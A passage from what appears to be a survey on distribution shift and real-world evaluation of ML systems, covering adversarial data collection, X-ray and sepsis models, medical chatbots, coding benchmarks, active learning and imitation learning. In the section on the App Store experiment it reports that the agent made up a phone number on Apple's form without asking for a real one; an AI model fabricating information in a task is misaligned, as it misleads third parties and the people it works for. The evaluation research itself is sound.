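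Further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes, the error stays above ε²/8 in some cases. They attribute this to a kind of forgetting. Each new batch of errors leaves less weight for the earlier batches, so a new classifier can stay within its error allowance while misclassifying examples that earlier classifiers got right.

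This is again a worst case, so they also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 images and on a set of inference problems. They first removed the examples that a base model got wrong, so that a perfect solution existed. The error of the vote still levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly stayed bad however long they continued.

Wrong or disputed labels make things worse. Suppose 5 percent of inputs have random yes-or-no labels and ε is 1 percent. Any classifier will be wrong on half of these, or 2.5 percent of all inputs, and on at most about another 1 percent. At least 70 percent of the errors that people collect will then have random labels, and the next classifier will train heavily on them. Dynabench has other people check the examples, which should remove simple mistakes but cannot settle cases where reasonable people disagree, as they often do about hate speech.

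A more complicated design reaches a lower error, about ε³, after nine rounds of collection. It runs the three-round process three times, feeding the errors of each combined classifier into the next run. For comparison, Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project with more than 20 rounds.

Both guarantees weaken if the original data is unlike the inputs of interest. The full bound for three rounds is of order ε² + εd, where d is a distance between the two distributions, of the kind Ben-David and his co-authors used. If d is large, most of the benefit disappears. The theory also assumes a fixed target distribution, so it does not cover a system in use whose inputs keep changing. New rounds might be useful for such a system simply because they collect newer data.

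### When one unfamiliar test predicts another

Researchers often test a model on a single out-of-distribution dataset and take a good result as a sign that it will cope with other shifts. Boglioni and colleagues tested this assumption for natural language inference. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on one of two standard datasets, using at most 128 examples, and repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others during training.

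A model that is getting better at the task tends to improve on both of two unfamiliar tests, so comparing its scores on them directly would be misleading. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that accuracy on the familiar data can predict. The made-up figures below, in percent, illustrate the method for two unfamiliar tests, A and B.

| Accuracy on familiar data | Test A | Predicted A | Test B | Predicted B |
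|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | 43 | 45 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | 57 | 55 |
| 90 | 82 | 80 | 58 | 60 |

The scores on A and B rise together, with an ordinary correlation of 0.87. For each test, one then fits a line that predicts the score from the familiar accuracy. Subtracting the predictions from the scores leaves +2, −2, −2, +2 for A and −2, +2, +2, −2 for B. The correlation between these remainders is −1. Whenever the model does better than predicted on A, it does worse than predicted on B. Boglioni and colleagues used a flexible curve instead of a line, but report that the choice made little difference.

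The remainders resemble what Miller and colleagues call effective robustness, except that here they come from different points in one model's training. If models acquired a general ability to handle shifts, the partial correlations should be mostly positive. Boglioni and colleagues instead found strong positive correlations for some pairs of tests and negative ones for others, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models.

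After training on the same dataset, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models were 96 and 98 percent accurate on familiar data. On SciTail, a test based on science questions, OPT scored 77 percent and OLMo2 61. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, OPT scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, and OLMo2 scored 70. Which model appears more robust therefore depends on the test used.

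The study covers one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the models may have trained on some of the tests. Its results are compatible with the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, because Boglioni and colleagues removed that kind of relationship and studied what remained. At least for the models they tested, a better than expected result on one shift was no reason to expect the same on another.

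## Systems observed in real use

If a system's performance on one unfamiliar test is a poor predictor of its performance on the next, a hospital or company has to observe the system in its own setting to learn how well it will work there. Researchers have done this with X-ray readers, hospital alarms, chatbots and programming assistants, and have often found a gap between test scores and performance in use. Distribution shift may cause this gap, but the test may also have measured the wrong thing, people may use the system in ways its makers did not expect, or the system may fit badly into the work around it.

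### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and on X-rays from Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

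| Training data | Same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

All five outside scores were lower than the corresponding inside scores, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a drop of a few points.

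The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined X-rays, the highest score in the table, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score is misleading because it was raised by the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two sources.

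A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and uses nothing else in the picture, has an AUC of 0.861. One can roughly reproduce this figure from the size of the datasets. About 92 percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If a random pneumonia case is paired with a random other X-ray, there is therefore about a 73 percent chance that the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from the NIH, and the rule ranks all such pairs correctly. In another 25 percent of pairs, both X-rays are from the same hospital, and the rule ranks half of those correctly by chance, which brings the total to about 86 percent.

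Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent but changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers changed only the rates.

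It is harder to say how much of the original drop came from each type of shift. The frequency of pneumonia differed between hospitals, which suggests label shift, but the X-rays also contained signs of where staff had taken them. The labeling methods differed too. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand, while the other two hospitals' labels came from two different programs that searched the reports for signs of disease. "Pneumonia" may therefore not have meant quite the same thing in all three datasets.

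In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) argues that distribution shift is only a symptom of *context shift*, his term for a meaningful change in the process that produces the data. The change may be in who is included in a dataset, when it is collected, or whether anyone is trying to fool the system. To find such changes, he recommends asking whom the task is for, where and why it takes place, and whether anyone is intervening in ways that could alter the inputs or the answers.

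A statistical comparison would show that the two hospitals' X-rays differ, but asking why staff took each one would reveal more. About 80 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays with a recorded type came from portable machines, mostly on inpatient wards, where more of the patients are seriously ill. A network can learn to recognise a portable X-ray and use it as a sign of pneumonia. A limitation of Groh's approach is that fully describing a context shift would take knowledge of the whole population and how it changes, whereas anyone with two samples can measure a distribution shift between them. His questions help people decide what to check, but they don't predict how much accuracy a system will lose.

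### How much is usually lost at another hospital

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed studies that tested image-reading algorithms on data from outside the institution that supplied the training data. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade press report on the review, more than 80 percent of the 86 algorithms did worse on the outside data, and 24 percent did substantially worse. If the source of the data made no difference, one would expect about half to do worse by chance.

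Most of the losses were modest. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external performance in 77 studies. The average loss was 6 percent, and 78 percent of the studies reported a drop of 10 percent or less. The results ranged from a 4 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. The tumour detector in WILDS, a collection of datasets chosen because their shifts harm performance, lost far more than the average in these studies.

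Differences in equipment can reduce a model's performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC on scans from another.

Two reviews from September 2026 suggest that average performance on outside data is a poor guide to how any particular model will perform. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists one model whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 96.4 to 98.2 percent at an outside hospital, and one whose AUC on voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model's score fell from about 82 percent to between 38 and 65 percent when its makers tested it on a language they had left out of its training. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic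 Lupus Erythematosus* found that models detected 92 percent of lupus cases on average in studies with only an internal test and 90 percent in studies with an outside test. But the review's 95 percent prediction interval for a new outside test ran from 32 to 99 percent. The two averages also come from different studies of different models, so they don't show that a given model loses only two points.

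An outside dataset may also share the bias of the original. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of patients with severe symptoms, who may be hard to recruit for a study anywhere. A model could then do equally well on two independent research datasets and still fail on the patients missing from both. Their other example is a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer from scans. Its data came from smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia, so nobody knew whether the winning program would mistake another lung disease for cancer.

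Dockès and colleagues also show that the way patients are excluded from a dataset affects whether reweighting can help. Suppose a model estimates tumour size from a scan whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard blurry scans, the mix of scans changes, but a given scan still indicates the same tumour size on average. This is covariate shift, and reweighting can help. If they instead exclude patients who received a low dose, a scan of a given brightness will usually indicate a smaller tumour in their data than in the hospital, because a higher dose accounts for more of the brightness. Reweighting the scans cannot correct this change in the relation between scan and tumour size.

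### An alarm for sepsis

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

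At the alert level the Michigan team studied, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review. About 70 of every 1,000 stays involve sepsis. The model catches about 23 of these cases, misses about 47, and raises about 170 false alarms.

Different definitions of sepsis, rather than distribution shift from Epic's hospitals to Michigan's, explain at least part of the gap between their results. Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.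 He and his colleagues also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins. The same model can have two different AUCs on the same patients if the testers define the disease differently.

The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which made this problem worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A score that rises after the order can closely match a billing code entered later, but it gives the doctor no new information.

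Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, using the scores it produced in real time (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. The table gives the AUC for whole stays and for predicting sepsis within the next four hours. It also gives the alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases, the share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis, and the number of alerts for each case within the next 12 hours.

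| Health system | AUC, whole stay | AUC, next 4 hours | Alert score | Correct | Alerts per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The revised model scored above Epic's range in two of the four systems, so a model's score in use is not always lower than the developer's. It also outperformed the old model in all four, where the old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had adjusted the revised model to their own data, so the study does not show how well it would perform without that adjustment.

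The differences between the rows look like distribution shift. The Michigan and Oregon sites are large teaching hospitals that treat complicated cases, and more of their patients develop sepsis after admission. The model seems better at recognising sepsis in patients who arrive with an infection. A hospital also can't copy another's alarm threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

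The choice of metric is another reason the two AUC columns differ. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a tester can either judge each stay once, for example by its highest score, or judge every score by what happens in the next few hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that many researchers use only the first method, and that outside tests of the original model had produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan's two AUCs for the new model, 0.82 and 0.75, come from the same patients.

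The speed of a hospital's blood tests also limits how many sepsis cases the alarm can catch. Epic advises ignoring scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. An alarm that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42 percent of all cases. Faster blood tests would raise that figure without any change to the model.

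The alarm may also have influenced the data used to judge it. The study counts a case as sepsis only if the patient received antibiotics and a test for infection, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues note that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new model was introduced. They did not study whether the alarm saved lives.

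### Good answers that people did not use

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when members of the public consult a language model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever sources they liked.

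When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2 percent. On both measures, they did no better than the people without a chatbot.

Both parts of the experiment used the same medical situations, so a change in the mix of illnesses can't explain the gap. Participants often left out important details and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. One could call the incomplete messages a distribution shift because they differ from the full written cases, but even a model that handled them perfectly would not help participants who ignored its answers.

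Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on complete written cases would not be evidence of that.

### When users' prompts change

People also change what they ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They divided the English messages by date, by place and by type of user, which meant how early someone had started using the service and how often they wrote.

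The main measure of how far two sets of prompts differ was a score called MAUVE. A language model converts 1,000 prompts from each set into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a program sorts these into clusters. P is the distribution of the training prompts over the clusters, and Q is that of the later prompts. For example, requests for stories might make up 40 percent of the training prompts but only 10 percent of the later ones. The program mixes the two distributions in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates how much P and Q each diverge from the mixture. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the two divergences trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A score near 1 means that each cluster is about equally common in both sets, and a score near 0 means that the sets hardly overlap.

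Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. They compared each with another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave better answers.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the twin | Beat the twin |
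|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73 percent fall in performance. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse than its counterpart's would lose every comparison, though users might never notice the difference.

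MAUVE was also a poor predictor of how often a model would lose. By that measure, prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, but models lost about twice as many comparisons across user types as across dates. The design may explain part of this, because for the later dates the twin trained on all prompts up to the test month, including the earlier months used to train the other model, while for types of user and places the two training sets came from separate groups. Among the comparisons by date, both the measured shift and the loss rate grew as the training data got older.

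The near-total defeats for users and places are surprising for models with the same starting point. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that frequent users often sent variations of one template, so a twin trained on the same group may have seen prompts very similar to the test prompts. Language may also have contributed, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts. The advantage would still be real under these explanations, because a deployed model also receives prompts from regular users in their own languages. But they make the result more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages than to the makers of a large general model.

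### Programs that pass their tests

Programming is unusual because testers can check many answers automatically. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source project, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works. By early 2025, models succeeded often enough that many people expected them to save programmers a lot of time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and random assignment determined whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had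 made them 20 percent faster.

The benchmark measured how often a model produces a working fix on its own, while the trial measured how long a person took to finish work that met the project's standards. The developers in the trial had to write prompts, wait, and check or repair the output. They also knew the code so well that help was less useful to them than to a newcomer. These differences mainly concern how the model fits into people's work and what is measured, though large, old projects with unwritten rules also differ from the usual test problems.

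Self-selection affected METR's later attempt to repeat the trial. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the original trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 percent faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups included zero. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR considered the results a likely underestimate of the speedup and began to change the trial's design. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools and should not be assumed to hold for current tools.

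Reviews by a project's maintainers can measure quality separately from other factors. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to judge AI-written fixes as they would any other contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted.

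The problems and the code were those of the benchmark, so this gap involves no distribution shift. The tests measured whether the program worked, while the maintainers also cared whether it was clear, fitted the rest of the code, and broke nothing else. The review may be too harsh on the models, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise.

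### One long task in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They can overstate it because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because they leave out much of the mess of real work. They can understate it because an agent may fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, a request limit or an unresponsive button. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks has nobody available to remove such obstacles, and each attempt has to be inexpensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which its agents built a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, and that would be too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

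Average and best-case performance also measure different things. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts gets an average score of 10 percent, but it has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. The average matters more to a customer who needs the job done today, while the best case is more useful for judging what may soon become common or what a determined criminal could do.

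Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose adding what they call open-world evaluations, and describe them along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** the agent works with real users, services or platforms instead of a sealed copy.
- **Complexity and duration:** the task has many dependent steps and would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** there are few enough for people to study each one closely.
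- **Human intervention:** people may help with obstacles that are incidental to the ability being tested.
- **Method of evaluation:** the result comes mainly from reading records of what the agent did, not from one overall score.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts. The compiler experiment ran in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that people studied in detail.

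For their own first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness that let it use a computer's command line and browser. Writing the app was easier than publishing it, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could also handle security certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass its review.

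The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness, though they acknowledge that this was a judgement call. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being asked, the agent reorganised these checks and cut their cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

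A record of only success or failure would not have shown that change, or some undesirable behaviour. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the picture advertising it in the store has visible formatting errors. Apple's approval was a rather weak test of quality, so even a real-world evaluation can use the wrong metric.

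A single success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds one time in 20 has a 5 percent chance of passing on its first attempt, so by the usual statistical standard one success rules out only success rates below 5 percent. The app was simple, and Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection. The researchers had also practised the pre-submission steps in two trial runs and spent about eight hours setting up accounts and equipment.

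Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. They recommend publishing the full records so that others can check the conclusions, and have released their own. Repeating the experiment later would not give a fair comparison either, because a future agent with internet access could find their account of how this agent did the task.

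## What mathematics says about learners that choose their inputs

The agent that published an iPhone app chose its own steps, and each step helped determine what it faced next. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to such a system, because it assumes that cases arrive independently of anything the learner does. Mathematicians have studied several simplified settings in which learners influence their own inputs. The simplest is active learning from a pool of unlabelled examples.

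### How much choosing can save

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1, with scores spread evenly over that range, and a manager counts every message above some cut-off as spam. The filter has to find her cut-off to within 0.001. If she labels m randomly chosen messages, the nearest labelled message on each side of the cut-off will be about 1/m away on average, so the filter needs about 1,000 labels. It needs about 3,000 for 95 percent confidence that a labelled message lies within 0.001 of the cut-off on a given side.

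A spam filter that chooses which messages a user labels can start with one that scores about 0.5. If the user labels it spam, the cut-off is lower, and if she labels it wanted, the cut-off is higher. Each label chosen this way halves the range where the cut-off could be, so ten labels reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original width. To locate the cut-off to within a millionth, the filter would need about 20 chosen labels or about a million random ones.

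*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines a learner's label complexity as the number of labels it requests. Active learning saves labels, but the learner still needs unlabelled inputs. The filter needs a pool of about 1,000 messages to have one near every score where it needs a label. This is worthwhile if messages are easy to collect and the manager's time is scarce.

### When choosing does not help

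*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed that a small change to the problem can remove most of the saving. Suppose the spam falls in one of 1,000 narrow bands of scores, each containing 0.1 percent of the mail. When the manager labels a message as wanted, the filter can rule out only that message's band. It has to check about 500 bands for an even chance of finding the spam. If the messages were picked at random, it would need about 690 labels, so choosing which messages to label helps little.

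If the band contains 20 percent of the mail, however, the filter will find a spam message after about five random labels and can then locate each edge of the band by halving, using about ten labels per edge. The same learner with the same set of possible rules therefore needs about 25 labels in one case and hundreds in the other. The learner doesn't know at the start which case it faces, because that depends on the true rule.

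Dasgupta's general result concerns pairs of rules that fit all the labels so far but disagree on more than a share ε of the inputs. While any such pair remains, the learner isn't guaranteed an error below ε. A good question eliminates many pairs whatever the answer is. If the best available questions are guaranteed to eliminate only a share ρ of the pairs, some rules take at least about 1/ρ labels to learn. ρ is one half for the cut-off and about ε for the narrow bands, where the learner needs roughly as many labels as it would without choosing its inputs.

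Inputs that are useful to label may also be rare. In another of Dasgupta's examples, labelling a few unusual inputs makes the problem easy, but if only one input in a million is of this kind, the learner has to search about a million unlabelled inputs to find one.

In 2008 Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argued that such lower bounds need careful interpretation, because active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially. The narrow band shows how both results can be true. Finding it may take hundreds of labels, but the learner only has to find it once. The learner can then locate the band's edges to within a millionth with about 20 more labels, while random labelling would need about a million. The lower bound matters most when the labels run out before the learner finds the band.

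Wrong labels reduce the saving further. If the manager mislabels one message in ten, the chance that ten labels in a row are correct is 35 percent, and a single wrong label can send the filter into the wrong half of the range permanently. If people make mistakes independently, five of them can label each message and the filter can use the majority label. All ten majority labels are then correct about 92 percent of the time, but this takes 50 labels instead of 10.

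Asking more people doesn't help if no available rule fits every case, for example if even the best cut-off disagrees with the manager's considered judgement on 5 percent of messages. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) gives a method for this situation. Its label complexity is never more than that of ordinary supervised learning, and is exponentially smaller for some sets of rules and some distributions.

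But the saving usually shrinks. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) compares bounds for algorithms that must reach the same result when rerun on fresh data. If the best possible rule has an error rate of ν and the learner may exceed it by ε, the bound for ordinary learning contains the factor 1/ε², while the bound for the last round of active learning contains ν²/ε². With ν at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, these factors are 10,000 and 25. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies both by 100, so the advantage no longer grows with accuracy as it did for the cut-off. If ν is 30 percent, the first factor is only about 11 times the second.

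All these results concern learners that can identify which rules are still possible. A real learner has to use a partly trained model to estimate which labels would be informative, and those estimates can be poor.

### Selected examples give biased estimates

A learner that selects hard cases for labelling overrepresents them in its labelled set, which raises the error rate measured on that set. Suppose a trained filter misclassifies 1 percent of the 900 easy messages in a pool and 40 percent of the 100 borderline ones, for an overall error rate of 4.9 percent. If it selects 50 easy and 50 borderline messages for labelling, its expected error rate on those is 20.5 percent, more than four times the rate on the whole pool.

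Importance weighting would bring the estimate back to 4.9 percent if the learner always drew from two fixed groups like these. But an active learner usually changes how it selects messages after every label and never picks the same message twice, so simple importance weights give biased results.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this situation. If the pool has N items, the learner will label M of them, and it picked its mth item with probability q, that item's weight is

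1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

When the learner makes its m-th pick, N − m + 1 items are left, so a random choice would have q = 1/(N − m + 1) and a weight of exactly 1. Suppose the learner labels 100 items from a pool of 1,000. An item that it was five times as likely to pick as a random choice would be gets a weight of 0.28 if picked first and 0.20 if picked last. An item that it was half as likely to pick gets 1.9 if picked first and 2 if picked last.

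The weights remove the bias only if every remaining item has some chance of selection. A learner that always picks the item with the least certain prediction breaks this rule, just as the missing type C broke the overlap condition for an ordinary test score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest having such a learner pick at random some of the time.

The correction made estimates noisier for types A and B, but it can also make them less noisy. If the learner picks each item with a probability proportional to the filter's loss on it, the first item's weight times its loss equals the average loss of the whole pool, whichever item it picks, so one label would give the exact answer. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing every loss in advance, but a learner that tends to pick high-loss items gets some of the benefit.

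Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless found that correcting the bias is often a mistake when training a neural network. The correction improved linear regression, but it slightly reduced the accuracy of a network with about 80,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its loss look too low, while an excess of hard examples makes the loss look too high. Removing only the second bias can therefore increase the total bias.

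They therefore recommend the weights mainly for models too simple to overfit much, which agrees with Shimodaira's results, and for very unbalanced data. If the training pool differs from the data in use, the correction matters less, because the distribution shift is likely to be the larger problem. They find that the weights usually help and have little downside in testing a finished model, where overfitting to the labelled examples is no longer an issue.

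### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

An active learner selects its inputs on purpose, but a learner that acts also selects its inputs, even if nobody intended it to. In imitation learning, a system trains on a record of the situations an expert met and what the expert did in each. A car that learns to steer this way trains mostly on views from the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the verge, its next input is a view the expert rarely had.

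Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's average error rate on the expert's inputs, and let each bad step cost at most 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would be. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate on the expert's inputs at that step. In the worst case, everything from then on goes wrong, at a cost of at most T. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected extra cost of at most

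(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) × T = Tε × T = T²ε.

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10 bad steps. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound, to 40, but only doubles the expected number, to 0.2.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because a late mistake can't spoil all 100 steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the same argument gives about 5 bad steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 4.7. The formula matches a task in which a wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it. About 90 percent of runs would then contain no mistakes, and in the rest about half of the steps would go wrong. A held-out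 test on the expert's inputs would correctly measure an error rate of 0.1 percent, while the error rate in use would be nearly 5 percent.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task itself and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
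4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the developers keep the version that does best on validation runs.

The expert can share control in early rounds so that a poor learner does not fill the dataset with situations that a better learner would never encounter. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, which included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best.

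The guarantee depends on u, the largest extra loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now be the error rate on the learner's own inputs. If we replace the expert with the learner one step at a time, each replacement adds at most u times the chance that the learner errs at that step, so the total extra loss is at most uTε. For example, if the expert can always recover with an extra loss of at most 5, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.5. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy with a bound of this form, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If a mistake is irreversible, as when the car goes off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

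DAgger needs an expert who will label whatever situations the learner reaches, which can be expensive or impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner can avoid the quadratic growth without such an expert if the expert being imitated always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent that behaviour exactly and uses one rule for all steps. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. The proof bounds the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the average error per step. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most an amount proportional to the run's length, so the expected shortfall grows only linearly with that length. The T²ε bound still holds when only the error per step is known.

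The type of action also matters, because a program can copy a button press exactly but can hardly ever do the same with a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound in tasks with continuous actions, like steering, even when the expert and the environment behave smoothly and predictably. It also proves that learners can avoid this if the expert's data covers enough situations.

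### Giving up reward for information

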